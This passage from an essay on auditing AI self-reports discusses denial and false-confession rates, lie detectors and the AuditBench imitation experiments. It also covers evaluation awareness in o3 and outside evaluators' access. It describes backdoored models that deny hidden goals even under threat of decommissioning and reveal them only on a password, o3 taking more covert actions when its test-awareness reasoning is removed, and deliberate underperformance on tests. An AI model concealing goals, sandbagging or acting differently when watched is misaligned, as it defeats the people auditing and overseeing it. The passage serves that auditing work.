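Denials are even weaker evidence when a model has learned to hide something. Prasanna, Tay and Westover questioned 14 of the AuditBench models in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026). On average, about 4, 7 or 22 percent of the answers disclosed the model's hidden habit, depending on how strongly the background instructions encouraged disclosure. If only 4 percent of answers disclose a hidden habit, a denial lowers the odds that the model has one by at most 4 percent.

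Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a model has a particular hidden goal and wants to reduce that chance to below 5 percent. If models with such a goal admit it 22 percent of the time and models without one falsely confess 1.5 percent of the time, one denial lowers the chance only to about 16.5 percent. For a single denial to be enough, models with the goal would have to admit it about 79 percent of the time.

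A model can also keep up a false denial under pressure. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2025), from the research group FAR.AI, describes a model trained to use the word "incidentally" when answering physics questions and to deny having a hidden goal. The model kept denying the goal even when an interrogator warned that developers would decommission it unless it confessed. It admitted the goal only when it heard a password. An interviewer without the password would have found the model consistent and resistant to leading questions, qualities that welfare interviews count in a model's favour.

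As a remedy, Lindsey suggests building lie detectors to check self-reports. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four such detectors for the UK AI Security Institute. They distinguish a weak hope, that lie detectors will be one useful auditing tool among many, from a strong hope, that the detectors will support confident claims, such as a 95 percent probability that a model does not believe it has a certain goal. A developer could rely on a model's denial only if something like the strong hope were fulfilled.

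The detectors did well on models instructed to lie. On 13 models trained to conceal a behaviour, the three detectors that don't rely on reading the model's reasoning had median balanced accuracies of 0.50, 0.52 and 0.65, where guessing gives 0.50. A judge that read the reasoning reached 0.82, but the researchers had selected training examples in which the hidden belief was visible in the reasoning, which favoured the judge. Cooney and colleagues conclude that the strong hope is well out of reach and the weak one remains plausible.

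It would be hard to show that a better detector had fulfilled the strong hope. To measure how many lies it misses, researchers need models that they know are lying, and establishing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection. The test cases will therefore tend to be lies that someone can already detect. A capable model might also make its lies easy to spot during the evaluation and save subtler ones for later. Even a perfect lie detector would miss a harmful goal that the model didn't know it had, because the model's denial would be sincere.

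The philosopher Kristina Šekrst (2026) argues in *Who Put the I in AI?* that a machine's statement is evidence for what it reports only if the statement refers to that machine and depends on the state it reports. Training can produce a denial of consciousness as easily as an affirmation, so neither should be trusted more than the other. The paper's experiments used small models and questions about consciousness, but the principle applies to safety interviews too.

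The principle allows investigators to treat admissions and denials differently. They can use an admission as a lead and check it against the model's behaviour and activations, so they don't have to trust what the model said. If they end the inquiry because of a denial, they are relying entirely on the model's statement.

If a denial can cancel later checks, a model with something to hide has a strong reason to lie. It gains much less from lying if the checks go ahead regardless. It could still confess to something minor to draw investigators away from something serious, so an admission shouldn't cancel other checks either.

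### False confessions

The argument for following up admissions fails if models often confess to habits they don't have. Cooney and colleagues asked the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B about four hidden habits it didn't have, with 40 questions on each, and it falsely confessed in 17.5 to 20 percent of its answers. Two newer Qwen models did so 0 to 2.5 percent of the time. Many experiments on hidden habits have used Llama 3.3 70B, and their confession rates are hard to interpret without an ordinary copy of the model for comparison.

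A model's answer can depend more on the wording of the question than on the facts. Both the ordinary Llama and a version that researchers had trained to have a hidden objective answered yes to "Do you have a hidden objective?" and no to "Do you have a secret objective?" Neither question distinguishes the two models, but an evaluator who had asked only the trained version the first question would have recorded a success.

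The rate of false confessions also varies by subject. Prasanna and colleagues tested a control model with no planted habit using the same procedure as for their other models. For 12 of the 14 habits, it appeared to confess at most 1.5 percent of the time. For the other two, emotional bonding with users and self-promotion, the rate was 16.5 percent, because a model pressed to name its goal often invents one about keeping users engaged or promoting its developer. An evaluator should therefore measure the false-confession rate separately for each question, on a model as similar as possible to the one under investigation.

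Details help investigators decide which admissions deserve attention. They can easily test a model's claim that it becomes more cheerful as a conversation goes on, but can do little with a claim to have "a hidden goal".

Prasanna and colleagues obtained that kind of admission indirectly. They trained an ordinary Llama 3.3 70B to imitate a suspect model's answers to everyday questions, then interviewed the imitator. Across the 14 habits, the imitators' average peak admission rates were 16, 40 and 65 percent under the three sets of instructions, compared with 4, 7 and 22 percent for the original models. The imitators seem to have learned the habit, or knowledge of it, more readily than the tendency to conceal it. One imitator described the growing cheerfulness even though it was trained only on single replies, which can't show a change over a conversation.

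The peak figures come from the stage of training at which each imitator admitted the most. This is reasonable when looking for leads, but it gives higher rates than a single interview would. The gains were much smaller when the imitator was an 8-billion-parameter Llama with a different starting point, and when the original model had learned concealment by another training method. The original models also denied things out of trained habit, not as a strategy for evading audits, and no existing test model reliably uses such a strategy. So if an imitator admits nothing, the original model may still be concealing something.

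### Whether a high score is good

The same score on an introspection test can support one part of a safety assessment and undermine another. A model's ability to detect changes to its internal state helps a developer that plans to use its self-reports as an alarm, but hinders one that plans to steer the model secretly during safety tests.

In some existing safety cases, low self-knowledge is the good result. Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues argue in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* that a model can't cause severe harm by scheming if it does badly enough on tests of either stealth or awareness of its own situation. They call the exact values of the pass marks "somewhat arbitrary". Their tests measure skills such as noticing and changing a limit in the model's own settings, so they are not introspection tests, but the same reasoning could apply to a model's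 ability to notice oversight through introspection.

Requiring either a high or a low score for release would create bad incentives. If release required a high score, developers could train on familiar kinds of injection and produce a model that detects those and little else. If release required a low score, they could train the model to say "no" while it still registered the change. In that case, a capable model might also underperform deliberately.

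If developers only had to disclose their results, one could publish a poor result and release the model anyway. A reasonable compromise is to require a pass mark only when a developer relies on an introspection result. Before the test, the developer would state which argument the result is meant to support and what error rates that argument needs. For example, to argue with 95 percent confidence that a model notices it is being steered less than 5 percent of the time, the developer would need 59 random steering trials with no detections. The elicited score would have to meet that standard too.

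### Who could run the tests

Outside evaluators can run Blandfort and Pawar's comparisons with ordinary access to a model, but concept injection needs white-box access, which the leading developers seldom grant. The strongest claims about introspection in commercial models therefore come from the companies that built those models.

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), published in May with the AI auditing institute AVERI, argues for changing this. Apollo tests models for deception before release, so it has a stake in wider access and experience working without it. The paper's main concern is evaluation awareness. In an experiment with OpenAI's o3, removing the model's written thoughts about being tested raised its rate of covert actions from 13.2 to 24.2 percent, and inserting such thoughts lowered the rate from 24.5 to 18.6 percent. The experiment required editing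 the model's reasoning, which evaluators with ordinary access could not have done.

Apollo wants outside evaluators to have, at minimum, the raw chain of thought, the model's activations, versions with fewer safeguards, and the ability to fine-tune the model. If a company steers a model to suppress evaluation awareness in its own tests, outside evaluators should get an equivalent tool. More generally, they should have the same access as the company's own teams unless the company can show they don't need it. Apollo suggests that governments could write such standards into guidance on the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The Code already lists activations, where appropriate, as part of adequate access for in-house evaluators.

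The main objection is that deeper access could expose trade secrets and create security risks. A model version with fewer safeguards is dangerous if it leaks, and a tool for steering a model can also weaken its refusals. Apollo replies that evaluators could work in protected, isolated environments. This is plausible, but Apollo leaves the technical details to future research and doesn't estimate the cost.

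Apollo's paper does not discuss introspection tests, and its proposals would only partly support them. Read access to activations would let outsiders train a probe but not inject a concept. With a tool that only suppresses evaluation awareness, they could measure whether a model notices that kind of steering, but they could not inject arbitrary concepts. That measurement would still be valuable for checking the companies' own safety tests.

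A narrower arrangement might be easier for developers to accept. The evaluator could send the developer's server a prompt, a concept to inject, and the layer and strength of the injection, and receive only the model's reply. The evaluator would choose at random which trials had an injection and keep the record. To check that the server made the injections, the evaluator could pair some strong ones with a request for a short story and see whether the concept appeared in it. The activations would never leave the developer's servers, but the evaluator would still have to trust the developer to run the model it planned to release.

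### What a published result should contain

- The exact version of the model, and any training it had on similar questions or interventions.
- The claim that the result supports and the error rates it requires, both fixed before the test.
- How the researchers made the changes and chose the test cases, including the layers and strengths they tried and rejected.
- The number of detections, misses, false alarms and unusable answers, with confidence intervals, for each question separately.
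- False alarms on strange prompts and, for hidden habits, false confessions from a clean model.
- The full prompts, with default and elicited scores side by side.
- How well a second model, or a question about AI agents in general, did on the same task.
- The expected share of real alarms at a stated rate of tampering or misbehaviour.
- Who ran the test, what access they had, and whether anyone outside the company could repeat it.
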